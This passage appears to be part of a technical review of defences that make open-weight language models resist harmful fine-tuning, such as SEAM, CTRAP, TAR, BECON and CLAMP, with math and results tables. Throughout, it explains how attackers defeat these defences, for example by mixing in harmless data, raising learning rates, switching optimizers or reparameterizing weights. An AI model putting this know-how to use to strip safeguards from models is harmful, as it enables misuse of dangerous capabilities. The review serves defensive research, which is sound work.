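Suppose a model has two weights, where g_a is (3, 4) and g_b is (4, 3). Each gradient has length 5, so the cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25, or 0.96. An attacker who takes one step on harmful data at a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). To a first approximation, this lowers the harmful loss by 0.25 and the benign loss by 0.24, so the attack doesn't harm the model's general ability. Now suppose training with SEAM has led to weights where g_a is the same but g_b is (−4, −3), which makes the cosine −0.96. The same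 step still lowers the harmful loss by 0.25, but it raises the benign loss by 0.24.

The full objective adds two more terms:

L = L_ul + α × L_up + β × L_sd

The unlearning term, L_ul, raises the loss on harmful answers, so the attacker has to train for longer and the damage has more time to build up. The utility term, L_up, trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.01. Minimizing the cosine exactly would require the Hessian, which is far too large to compute for a language model, so they estimate the part they need by comparing gradients at two nearby sets of weights.

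Each term had a separate effect in their experiments. When trained without the utility term, the model was close to guessing on general tests before any attack. When trained without the cosine term, it kept most of its general ability after attacks. When the researchers kept the cosine term but cut β to 0.0001, an attack at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ produced a model that was both harmful (67.5 on a scale of 0 to 100) and capable.

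### Results for SEAM

Wang and colleagues built SEAM into Llama 2 7B using 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 harmless instructions. The defended model did about as well as the original on general tests and at learning four harmless tasks. They attacked it by training it on 1,000 other BeaverTails examples for 250 steps. The table shows averages over 20 repeats. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 100, and general accuracy is the average score on four standard benchmarks, which was 50.8% for the defended model before the attack.

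| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | General accuracy, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General accuracy, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The SEAM model stays harmless and mostly capable at low learning rates but collapses at high ones, where its answers become strings of punctuation and short words such as "the" and "to". Raising the learning rate defeated RepNoise, but with SEAM it only destroys the model faster.

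The SEAM paper also reports much longer attacks at very low learning rates. After 12,500 steps at 10⁻⁶, harmfulness was 9.9 and general accuracy was 39.2%. After 50,000 steps, harmfulness was zero and accuracy had dropped to 25.7%. This is better evidence of durability than TAR has, because longer training left the attacker worse off. The evidence is incomplete because the paper gives only the scores at the end of each run, and an attacker can save the model at regular intervals and keep the best version.

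Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its general accuracy exceeds 30%. They report that none of the attacks in their main series managed this, but some in their other tables did:

- Llama 3 8B, attacked at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, reached a harmfulness of 12.6 with 35.5% accuracy.
- Llama 3 3B, attacked at 10⁻⁴, reached 17.5 with 40.4% accuracy.
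- Llama 2 7B, defended with seven of the BeaverTails categories and attacked with the other seven at 2 × 10⁻⁵, reached 11.7 with 49.7% accuracy.

These scores are still far below those of undefended models, most of which scored above 75 in the same tests. But they show that some models can become mildly harmful before they collapse.

The researchers also tried to repair a collapsed model. Fifty epochs of training on 10,000 examples barely raised its general accuracy, and they conclude that recovery could take as much computation as training from scratch. But an attacker has little need to repair a ruined copy, because they still have the original download. They lose only the computing time of the failed attempt, which was 250 steps in these experiments.

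### Collapse to a single word

CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", uses the same principle but simulates one step of the attack. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, train the model to minimize

ℓ(θ; alignment data) + λ × ℓ_collapse(θ − α × ∇ℓ(θ; harmful data); general data)

The first term is ordinary safety training. The second measures how close the model is, after a single gradient step on harmful data, to answering every prompt with one fixed word, such as "error". This collapse loss is the average of −log p(e), where p(e) is the probability that the model gives to the fixed word, so it is low when the model has collapsed. Training favours weights that behave normally at release but become useless after one harmful step.

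Yi and colleagues turned to collapse because removal had failed in their tests. They attacked Llama 2 7B models defended with RepNoise and another unlearning method, and after about 400 steps both were as harmful as an undefended model. They argue that selective removal can't work because a capable model uses its general abilities to relearn whatever it lost. This argument is convincing for compliance, which BeaverTails mostly tests, but not for facts that are in neither the weights nor the attack data.

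The CTRAP paper reports that CTRAP protected three models better than RepNoise and the other methods it compared, in attacks with up to 500 harmful examples and 20 epochs. Its explanation of the mechanism is harder to follow. It reports that the collapse loss rises during harmful fine-tuning and takes this as a sign that the trap has worked, but by its own definition the loss should fall as a model collapses.

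CTRAP did poorly when Zloczower and colleagues tested it independently. They also tested SDD, which trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that undoing this habit should damage its ability to follow instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models, including those using CTRAP and SDD, finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness score on a 0-to-1 scale. In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, as collapse-based defences are designed to ensure.

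The published results for TAR, SEAM and CTRAP don't allow a ranking. TAR's main tests measure hazardous knowledge, while those of SEAM and CTRAP measure harmful answers on BeaverTails. The attacks and scoring also differ. *TamperBench* (2026), a shared set of attacks and tests for open-weight models, describes this lack of comparable evaluation as a crisis for the whole field.

### Preventing the collapse with harmless data

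A collapse-based defence assumes that the attacker trains only on harmful data. But an attacker who wants a capable model has a reason to train on harmless data as well, and plenty of it is freely available.

In the two-weight example, the SEAM model had a harmful gradient of (3, 4) and a benign gradient of (−4, −3). If the attacker trains on both losses with equal weight, the gradients add up to (−1, 1), and a step at a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weights by (0.01, −0.01). Both losses fall by 0.01, so the model's general ability improves slightly and the attack still makes progress, but 25 times more slowly than before. Adding harmless data has therefore replaced the collapse with a slowdown, which the attacker can overcome with more training steps. A small step can lower both losses unless the two gradients are exactly opposed. SEAM controls the angle between them only at the released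 weights, and the gradients change once the attacker starts training.

Wang and colleagues tested this in two ways, both based on a 250-step attack. In one test, they mixed harmful examples into a harmless dataset. At the highest harmful share, 20%, the SEAM model's general accuracy was 50.8%, almost the same as before the attack, so the harmless data did prevent the collapse. The model's harmfulness score still reached only 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. Something else must have limited the harm, most likely the slower learning that the unlearning term causes. However, the score rose steadily with the share of harmful data, from 4.0 to just below the researchers' cut-off of 10, and they didn't report a longer run.

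In the other test, the attacker trained on harmful data and added the loss on harmless data with a weight of up to 0.2. This barely helped. General accuracy after the attack rose from 42.7% to 44.6%, and harmfulness reached 9.4. The test doesn't rule out that a larger weight would work. In the two-weight example, the attacker would need a weight of more than 0.96 to stop the benign loss from rising. Three of the SEAM harmfulness scores are identical in the two tests, possibly because of a copying mistake, so the exact scores may be unreliable.

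CTRAP's results support the same conclusion. Yi and colleagues found that on mixed data the model learned harmful answers more slowly, and the trap also took effect more slowly. Zloczower and colleagues ran long attacks, but they trained on harmful data alone, so their results don't settle what happens on mixed data. Wang and colleagues leave attacks that preserve a model's general ability to future work.

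The design of these defences does not rule out such an attack. Weights that make the model both harmful and capable exist, since anyone can produce them by fine-tuning an undefended version. A collapse-based defence has to keep gradient descent from finding them for every mixture of data the attacker might choose, and neither SEAM nor CTRAP comes with a proof that it does. The attacker's choice of data may therefore matter more than the number of fine-tuning steps.

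*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) also found that both TAR and SEAM can be bypassed without fine-tuning, because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. Both methods assume that an attacker has to fine-tune it.

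## Shaping the loss surface so that harmful training stalls

TAR, SEAM and CTRAP rely on their protection carrying over to attacks that are longer than the ones the developer planned for, or different from them. Another line of work starts from the mathematics of gradient descent, which relates the speed of training to the shape of the loss surface. If a developer can make the harmful loss surface difficult enough for gradient descent, they may be able to prove in advance that training toward harm will be slow.

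### Raising the condition number of the harmful task

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analysed an attacker who uses linear probing. This attacker freezes most of the model, called the feature extractor, and trains only a simple linear classifier on the features it produces. To make the mathematics tractable, the researchers also assumed that the feature extractor is linear, so it just multiplies each input by a square matrix θ. If the classifier minimizes squared error, the Hessian of the attacker's loss is, up to a constant factor,

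H(θ) = θᵀ K θ

where K = XᵀX describes how the attacker's inputs, X, vary. The developer controls θ and can therefore change the Hessian's condition number, κ, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest.

Zheng and colleagues call a model immunized if κ for the harmful task is much higher with θ than on the raw inputs, κ for the primary task (the model's intended job) is no higher than before, and the model still does the primary task about as well. These conditions roughly correspond to three of the four immunization criteria, namely resistance, trainability and stability, but the trainability condition covers only the task the developer trained the model on.

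For example, suppose a model has two features. The primary data vary mostly in the first, so the primary task's loss has a curvature of 100 along the first feature and 1 along the second. The harmful data vary mostly in the second, so the harmful task's curvatures are 1 and 100. Both tasks have a condition number of 100. If the developer divides the first feature by 10, the curvature along it falls by a factor of 100 for both tasks. The primary task's curvatures become 1 and 1, which lowers its condition number to 1, while the harmful task's become 0.01 and 100, which raises its condition number to 10,000.

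This works only because the two datasets vary in different directions. If they varied in the same way, K would be the same for both and every θ would affect them equally. That could be a serious problem for language models, since hazardous biology and ordinary biology share most of their vocabulary and style. The Hessian also depends on the inputs but not on the labels, so a harmless task with the same inputs has the same high condition number.

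To find a suitable θ, the method adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

R_well = ½ × (largest σ² − average σ²), for the primary task

R_ill = 2 / (average σ² − smallest σ²), for the harmful task

σ stands for the singular values of each task's Hessian. R_well is zero when all the singular values are equal, and R_ill shrinks as the smallest falls further below the average. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough training step on either penalty alone moves κ in the intended direction, provided the relevant largest or smallest singular value is unique. Their algorithm combines both penalties with the primary task's loss, and they acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold for the combination.

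The experiments tested the method on linear models and on two image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet18 and ViT. The table shows how many times larger κ was after immunization, compared with the raw inputs for the linear models and the original network for the classifiers.

| Model and "harmful" task | Change in harmful κ | Change in primary κ | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | × 18.9 | × 0.05 | not applicable |
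| Linear, handwritten digits | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | not applicable |
| ResNet18, car models | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, car models | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

It is difficult to slow training on the harmful task without also slowing it on the primary task. With only the harmful-task penalty, the condition number κ on the house-price data rose 90-fold for the harmful task, but it also rose 72-fold for the primary task. With both penalties, the method separated the two tasks in all 90 pairs of handwritten digits tested, while a simpler method that optimized the condition numbers directly failed in 32.

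The figures for the image classifiers are rougher because the researchers saved memory by estimating κ from random groups of 100 images. Each group can reveal curvature in at most 100 directions, whereas ResNet18 produces 512 features. The researchers also measured the accuracy of attackers' classifiers on the car models, and these classifiers learned more slowly with their method than with the alternatives.

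### What the convergence bound guarantees

The case for raising κ rests on a standard result about gradient descent. If w* is the attacker's best possible classifier and wₜ is the classifier after t steps, then

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × ‖w₀ − w*‖²

Each step shrinks the squared distance to the optimum by at least a fraction 1/κ. This requires a suitable fixed learning rate and a strongly convex loss, one that curves upward by at least some minimum amount in every direction.

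At κ = 10, each step removes at least 10% of the squared distance, so the bound guarantees a fall to 1% of the starting value after about 44 steps. At κ = 1,000, it guarantees the same fall after about 4,600 steps. For large κ, this number is roughly 4.6 × κ, so the largest increase in the table, a factor of 20.9, raises it by about the same factor. That is a modest obstacle, because training a linear classifier on frozen features is one of the least compute-intensive forms of fine-tuning.

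Both 44 and 4,600 are finite, as is the number for any other finite κ. The theorem therefore guarantees that the attacker will eventually succeed, so condition-number immunization can provide at most weak resistance. Making κ infinite by completely flattening one direction wouldn't help. In a strictly quadratic loss, a direction with no curvature doesn't affect the loss once the others are at their best values, so the attacker doesn't need to make progress in it.

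The linear case also shows that this method does not depend on removing information. If θ is invertible, the classifier on top can reverse it, which is why Zheng and colleagues can guarantee that the model loses no performance on the primary task. For the same reason, the best classifier an attacker could train for the harmful task is exactly as good as before. The attacker can find it without gradient descent, since linear algebra solves a least-squares problem directly. Solving directly is impractical for billions of weights, but an attacker who trains only a small classifier could do this or something close to it.

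The condition number also depends on which weights are trained. The analysis covers an attacker who keeps the feature extractor frozen. Training the whole network involves a different Hessian, which the theorem does not cover.

### Fast progress on a badly shaped surface

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, by Nguyen, Le and colleagues, raises the more basic objection that the convergence bound is an upper limit on the remaining distance. A low κ proves that training can be fast, but a high κ only weakens that guarantee and doesn't prove that training will be slow.

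The toy loss from the start of this reference, ½(100x² + y²), is a good example. Its condition number is 100, so the bound guarantees a fall in squared distance to 1% only after about 458 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, training that starts at x = 1 and y = 1 gets there in about 195. But the attacker cares about the loss, which drops from 50.5 to 0.49 in the first step because that step eliminates the steep direction's contribution, 99% of the initial loss.

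Nguyen and colleagues therefore derived lower bounds, which limit how fast an attack can succeed. Write gap for the amount by which the harmful loss exceeds its minimum, η for the learning rate, σ_max for the largest singular value of the Hessian and gᵢ for the gradient at step i. For κ above 2 and learning rates from 1/(κσ_max) up to 2/σ_max, the bound is

gap after t steps ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ × starting gap − (η − 1/(κσ_max)) × (1 − 1/κ²) × Σ (1 − 1/κ)³⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁻ⁱ⁾ × ‖gᵢ‖²

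where the sum runs over steps 0 to t − 1. (The published formula omits step 0, which makes it false after a single step, but including that step repairs it.) A similar bound covers smaller learning rates.

The first term is large when κ is high. The second subtracts an amount that depends on the squared gradients along the way, so a high κ guarantees slow training only if the gradients are also small. In the toy example, the first gradient is so large that the bound after one step is about −50, which is too low to be informative. If training starts at x = 0 and y = 1, the gradient has length 1 and the bound guarantees a remaining gap of at least 0.475, compared with the original 0.5. The actual remaining gap is 0.490. Training is slow only from the second start, even though κ is 100 in both cases.

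A plateau, or region with small gradients, can lie far above the minimum if the surface curves very little, even though small gradients usually suggest that training is nearly finished. For a strongly convex loss with gradient g, the gap is at most ‖g‖² / (2σ_min), where σ_min is the smallest singular value of the Hessian. If the gradient has length 0.1, the loss can be at most 0.005 above its minimum when σ_min is 1, but up to 5 above when σ_min is 0.001. A high plateau therefore needs at least one direction of very low curvature, so the condition number still matters.

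These bounds don't guarantee lasting protection either. At κ = 1,000, the first term falls to about 5% of the starting gap after 1,000 steps and to practically nothing after 10,000. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum and no other flat points, so plain gradient descent with a suitable learning rate always converges to that minimum. A large language model's loss isn't convex, so it could contain points where training stalls permanently, but the theorem then doesn't strictly apply. The analysis also assumes that the attacker uses the full dataset at every step instead of small random batches.

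### BECON's two losses

The researchers turned this theory into a method called BECON, which adds two kinds of loss to ordinary safety training.

The plateau loss simulates one small step of an attack. It moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest:

θ_pert = θ − ρ × g / ‖g‖

The method then penalizes the drop in harmful loss, L_harmful(θ) − L_harmful(θ_pert), which for small ρ is about ρ × ‖g‖. Training with this penalty therefore shrinks the harmful gradient. The method gives more weight to harmful examples whose loss changes most under the simulated step, since those offer the attacker the quickest gains.

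The other loss tries to raise the harmful condition number without calculating the Hessian, which would have billions of rows and columns. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into several groups and computes the average gradient of each group. Under a standard approximation to the Hessian, the largest squared gradient length gives a lower limit on the largest singular value, and the smallest gives an upper limit on the smallest non-zero one (both up to a constant). Training pushes the largest up and the smallest down. The complete objective is

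L_align + λ₁ × L_plateau + λ₂ × (smallest ‖gₖ‖²) − λ₃ × (largest ‖gₖ‖²)

where L_align is the ordinary safety-training loss, gₖ is the gradient for group k and the λ values set the balance.

This takes much less computation than working with the Hessian, but the link to the condition number is loose. A handful of group gradients can describe only a few directions of the surface. The approximation also requires labels sampled from the model's own predictions, but the researchers used the real harmful answers to simplify the calculation. The terms partly conflict, because the plateau loss shrinks the harmful gradient while the last term enlarges the gradient of one group.

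An ablation supports the researchers' view that gradient size matters more. They trained Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. After ordinary safety training, 23.9% of the model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful. Adding only the condition-number terms lowered this to 20.1%, adding only the plateau loss to 10.4%, and adding both to 3.7%. However, the condition-number terms may have had little effect because the estimate was crude, so the result isn't conclusive evidence against the original idea.

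### Results on fine-tuning services

The ablation simulates a fine-tuning service, in which a company keeps the weights and trains the model on data a customer uploads. The attacker can hide harmful examples in the data but can't change the learning rate or the number of steps.

With 20% harmful data, BECON had the lowest rate of harmful answers in eight of nine comparisons with four other methods, across three models and three harmless tasks. Its highest rate was 16.2%, for Gemma 2 9B trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 40.8% after ordinary safety training. On Llama 2 7B with the mathematics problems, raising the share of harmful data from zero to 25% raised BECON's rate from 1.9% to 7.1%, while the rate after ordinary safety training rose from 2.1% to 27.9%. The models defended with BECON learned the harmless tasks about as well as the others, and often better.

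### Results on open weights

When the developer releases the weights, the attacker also controls the training settings. The researchers fine-tuned defended versions of Llama 2 7B on harmful BeaverTails data alone, using LoRA, and varied either the number of epochs or the learning rate. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. The scores for five epochs match those for a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so these were evidently the default settings.

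| Attack setting | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs at 10⁻⁵ | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 epochs | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 epochs | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 epochs | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 epochs | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 28.5 | 10.2 | 1.1 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 56.1 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 55.8 | 54.5 | 47.9 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 54.1 | 52.4 | 54.8 |
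| Learning rate 10⁻³ | 54.9 | 56.1 | 54.5 |

BECON almost completely blocks the weakest attacks, but its advantage disappears as attacks get stronger. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* says it continues to resist many of the attacks with 75 to 100 epochs or high learning rates, which overstates its resistance. After 100 epochs it is only 2.4 points better than TAR, and at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ it is the worst of the three. These results don't include an undefended model, so it isn't clear whether any protection remains at that point. The paper's conclusion that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning "rather than preventing it" fits the results better.

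The theory suggests at least two reasons for the decline. First, the plateau loss checks only a single short step from the released weights, and nothing in the objective controls the surface further away. Second, BECON's bounds assume plain gradient descent, but the attacker used AdamW, a common optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, AdamW takes almost the same steps, so a plateau that would stall plain gradient descent may barely slow AdamW.

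Immunization moderately reduced the model's general capabilities. Its MMLU score fell by only half a point, to 45.1%, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%. The immunized model learned to classify news articles better than the original (88.5% against 84.1%) and to solve mathematics problems slightly worse (16.0% against 18.2%).

### Results on relearned biology

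BECON also helped an unlearned model resist retraining. One experiment compared two versions of Zephyr 7B trained to forget WMDP-Bio material, one with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make chosen answers less likely, and one with NPO plus BECON's losses. Both started at about 26% accuracy, close to guessing. Three epochs of retraining on the forgotten material raised the NPO model to 51% but left the BECON model at 26%. In a separate test with 60 retraining examples, the NPO model reached 63% and the BECON model 36%.

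These differences are large, but the attacks are very short. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were tested against a far longer attack, and the BeaverTails results show how quickly BECON's protection can fade even when it works at first. The tests also don't show that BECON removed any biology knowledge. Its losses only change how the model responds to training, so a score that stays at 26% probably means the attack stalled before recovering knowledge that is still in the weights.

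### A trap with a bound on the whole attack

*Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* makes the related criticism that nothing guarantees the protection from condition-number methods will persist as training continues. It proposes creating a trap, a low point in the loss surface where gradient descent settles while the model is still bad at the harmful task.

A condition-number defence is designed to make the attacker's training converge as slowly as possible. A trap can let training converge quickly, as long as the weights settle at a point where the model still performs poorly on the harmful task. In principle this offers strong resistance, because further training steps don't change the weights once they have settled.

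*Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into CLAMP, which tries to make harmful training contractive, so that each update is smaller than the one before. This property yields a bound on the attacker's progress beyond the steps that the developer simulates, and CLAMP trains the model to minimize the attacker's predicted improvement from step zero to infinity. It also penalizes curvature along the directions in which harmful training moves, and this curvature can be calculated without the Hessian.

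A geometric series shows how contraction can limit an endless attack. If the first update has length s and every later update is at most q times as long as the previous one, with q below 1, the total distance the weights can ever travel is at most

s + sq + sq² + … = s / (1 − q)

If the first update has length s = 0.1 and each later update is at most q = 0.9 times as long as the one before, the weights can move a total distance of at most s/(1 − q) = 1. If every set of weights within that distance of the released weights is bad at the harmful task, the attack fails no matter how many steps it runs. This bound requires the ratio between successive updates to stay at or below some fixed number less than 1. Updates of length 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink, but their ratios approach 1 and their total length grows without limit.

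Contraction isn't enough by itself, because successful training often contracts too as the weights approach a good solution. The defence works only if the weights contract toward a point where the harmful loss is still high, and the developer has to show this for regions that the simulated attack never reaches.

Sarker and colleagues report that CLAMP withstood long fine-tuning of image classifiers, image generators and language models while preserving harmless uses. This goes further than the claim made for BECON, which is that it slows an attack. But a prediction about infinitely long training depends on the assumption that contraction continues, and no experiment can run long enough to confirm that.

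### How a change of learning rate opens the trap

Whether training contracts depends on the attacker's procedure as well as on the model. Let x be the distance of one weight from the bottom of a trap where the loss is ½hx², so that h is the curvature. One step of gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηh) × x

With h = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.9. If x starts at 1, the first update has length 0.1 and each later update is 0.9 times as long as the one before, so x approaches zero but never leaves the trap. An attacker would gain nothing from this procedure, however many steps they ran.

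With the same trap and a learning rate of 2.5, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so the weight jumps over the bottom and lands further away on the other side. A weight that starts 0.01 from the bottom is more than 1 away after 12 steps. Once the weight passes the edge of the trap, the formula for the trap no longer applies, and training may find a slope that leads to a low harmful loss.

The trap holds for unlimited steps when the learning rate η is between 0 and 2/h, where h is the curvature, and fails above that. An attacker who exceeds this limit may well wreck the model, but they can use a high rate for only a few steps, return to a normal one, and start again from the original download if the attempt goes badly. A flatter trap holds at higher rates, since halving h doubles the limit. The developer would need a limit so high that any rate above it also destroys the model's useful abilities.

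A trap in a real model also has to curve upward in every direction that the attacker's training can use. Suppose one direction curves slightly downward, with curvature h = −0.01. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1.001. A displacement of one millionth takes about 13,800 steps to grow to 1, so the model would look trapped in a test of several thousand steps and then escape. Random batches are enough to cause the initial displacement. An attacker who adds parameters also adds directions that the developer never checked.

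Changing the optimizer changes the update rule, so a proof for plain gradient descent doesn't automatically cover momentum or AdamW. Li and colleagues found that CLAMP's protection weakened when they raised the learning rate, and that condition-number immunization weakened when they switched to Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based.

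## The two strategies under the same attacks

Most of the results so far come from tests that each defence's developers designed themselves, using their own models, attack data and measures of success. Few of these tests run the same attack against both a removal method and an obstruction method. Rosati and colleagues did this in their work on convergence rates, running one relearning attack on ten earlier defences.

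### A relearning sweep over ten defences

The researchers downloaded models that other teams had released, fine-tuned each on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and tested it on 255 others. Each step used six questions, so three passes through the data took 510 steps. A run ended early if test accuracy passed 60%, which counted as a successful attack. It also ended early if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. That counted as a successful defence, because the attacker had broken the model.

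They repeated each run with three random seeds and varied the learning rate. Below 10⁻⁶, no model passed 60% within 510 steps, and above 3 × 10⁻⁵ training broke the models, so the sweep covers roughly the whole usable range. The table gives the average number of steps to pass 60% for some of the models.

| Model | Starting accuracy | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
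| RMU | 25.9% | not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | not within 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Strong filter (*Deep Ignorance*) | 40.8% | not tested | not tested | not within 510 | 126 |

All ten earlier defences failed at the highest learning rate. TAR lasted longest among those applied after pretraining, but it withstood only 66 steps, which is few given the 48,000 simulated attack steps its developers ran. Each simulated attack was 64 steps long. The similarity to 66 may be a coincidence, since the simulated and actual attacks used different data.

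The smaller differences in the table mean little. The researchers seem to have checked accuracy only every ten steps, and the standard deviation for RepNoise at the highest rate was 15 steps, so we can't rank RepNoise against RMU from this sweep.

A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate would have reached the opposite conclusion about most of these defences. At 10⁻⁶, four of the defended models in the table stayed below 60% for all 510 steps, while the undefended model passed it after 93. Of those four, the RMU model had reached 55.8% by the end and would probably have passed 60% soon afterwards, whereas the TAR model had moved only from 29.0% to 30.7%. For the TAR model, 510 steps at this rate are too few to tell whether the barrier is permanent or just a long plateau, but an attacker can get past it in 66 steps by using a higher learning rate.

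Rosati and colleagues looked for the cause of this slowness. A layer whose weights stretch some inputs very strongly can make the loss surface steep, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps. But the singular values of the defended models' weights, which measure this stretching, were close to those of the undefended model, so the defences had not made the loss surface unusually steep. In the runs where RepNoise and NPO resisted the attack, the gradients became small and the loss stopped changing. They attribute this to the defences leaving the model on a nearly flat part of the harmful loss surface. Small steps make almost no progress there, but larger ones cross it.

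The RepNoise model had lasted all 510 steps of the attack, but it failed after about 26 when a function-preserving reparameterization made the loss surface steeper. Such a reparameterization changes the weights, and can change how the model trains, but leaves every output the same. This is strong evidence that RepNoise had not removed the biology knowledge, because a change of this kind can't add knowledge to a model. The knowledge must have come from the weights or the attack data, and both were the same as before.

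### The filtered model's lead

At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the filtered model lasted almost twice as long as TAR. It was also the only one of the ten models to stay below 60% for all 510 steps at 10⁻⁵. The comparison has several confounds, so it does not establish that removal is twice as effective as obstruction.

The most serious problem is that the filtered model is a different network. O'Brien and colleagues trained it from scratch, while the other defences started from Meta's Llama models. The fair comparison would be with O'Brien's unfiltered model, which has the same design and nearly the same training. Rosati and colleagues don't report how many steps that model needed, but they note that it learned effectively only at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and above, which is why the table has gaps. Filtering would have doubled the attacker's work if the unfiltered model needed 60 steps at the highest rate, and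 multiplied it by more than twelve if that model needed ten.

The models also started from different scores. The filtered model had to gain 19 percentage points to reach the threshold, compared with 34 for RMU and 31 for TAR, yet it took the longest, so correcting for the difference would favour it.

The result also looks very different from that of *Deep Ignorance*, where the filtered model resisted fine-tuning for 10,000 steps. The attack data probably explains much of the difference. O'Brien's attack used scientific papers, so the model had to extract the relevant facts and then apply them to questions. The 2026 sweep trained directly on questions from the benchmark, in the same format as the test.

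The two studies also scored the models on different questions. The 2026 sweep used the full benchmark, including the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped because models could answer them from the options alone. Suppose fine-tuning taught the filtered model only to spot the right option in all 405 of those questions, and its accuracy on the other 868 stayed at 35.4%, its score before any attack. Its total would be about 56%, and it would need only about 41% on the other 868 to pass 60%. This is an extreme case, since a smaller model may not learn every shortcut, but it shows how a model could get most of the way to the threshold without learning much biology.

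Near-duplicate questions could have a similar effect if one is in the attack data and the other is in the test. Deeb and Roger removed such questions, but Rosati and colleagues do not describe doing so. The threshold is also higher than the 48.2% that undefended Llama scored before the attack, so passing it requires more than recovering what the defence removed.

The learning rate may also have contributed. O'Brien's main attack used 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is between the rate at which the filtered model withstood 510 steps in the sweep and the rate at which it failed. But the learning rate alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 126 steps and 10,000.

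The sweep is more useful as evidence about the other defences. A model that never learned the hazardous biology shows roughly how many questions it takes to learn to pass this test. The filtered model passed 60% after training on about 760 questions, and the RMU model after about 140. It's hard to believe that 140 questions taught the RMU model everything it needed, so it probably still held most of the knowledge. This agrees with Deeb and Roger, who recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy from models unlearned with RMU. The two networks differ, so the estimate is rough, but a factor of more than five leaves some room for error.

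The filtered model scored above 60% after an attack whose data contained 1,020 questions with their answers, so filtering may still have removed the knowledge. The result shows that filtering offers little protection against an attacker whose goal is a high score on this benchmark. The score doesn't show whether the attacked model knew much more about weapons.

### A different order for harmful answers

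Rosati and colleagues also attacked RepNoise and TAR with harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. An attack succeeded once a classifier labeled more than 60% of the model's answers as harmful. The table gives the average number of steps an attack needed to succeed.

| Learning rate | Undefended Llama 3.1 8B | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 293 | not within 2,597 | not within 2,597 |
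| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 96 | 216 | 103 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 76 | 143 | 76 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 63 | 130 | 76 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 63 | 46 |

RepNoise now does better than TAR, although TAR lasted twice as long on biology questions at the highest rate. TAR barely slows the attack except at the lowest rate. This fits how the two models were built, since RepNoise's developers trained it on BeaverTails, while TAR's main purpose was to restrict hazardous knowledge.

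Like the filtering comparison, this one is weakened by a difference in starting models, since the released RepNoise model comes from Llama 2 7B Chat and the undefended reference is Llama 3.1 8B. Even so, a defence's rank clearly depends on what the attacker wants. A removal method has no obvious place in this table, because a model's tendency to comply doesn't depend on specialist facts.

At 10⁻⁶, neither defended model passed the threshold in 2,597 steps, but at the end the classifier judged about 10% of the RepNoise model's answers harmful and 58% of the TAR model's. The two models would look equally safe if compared only by number of steps.

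### Repeating the same attack

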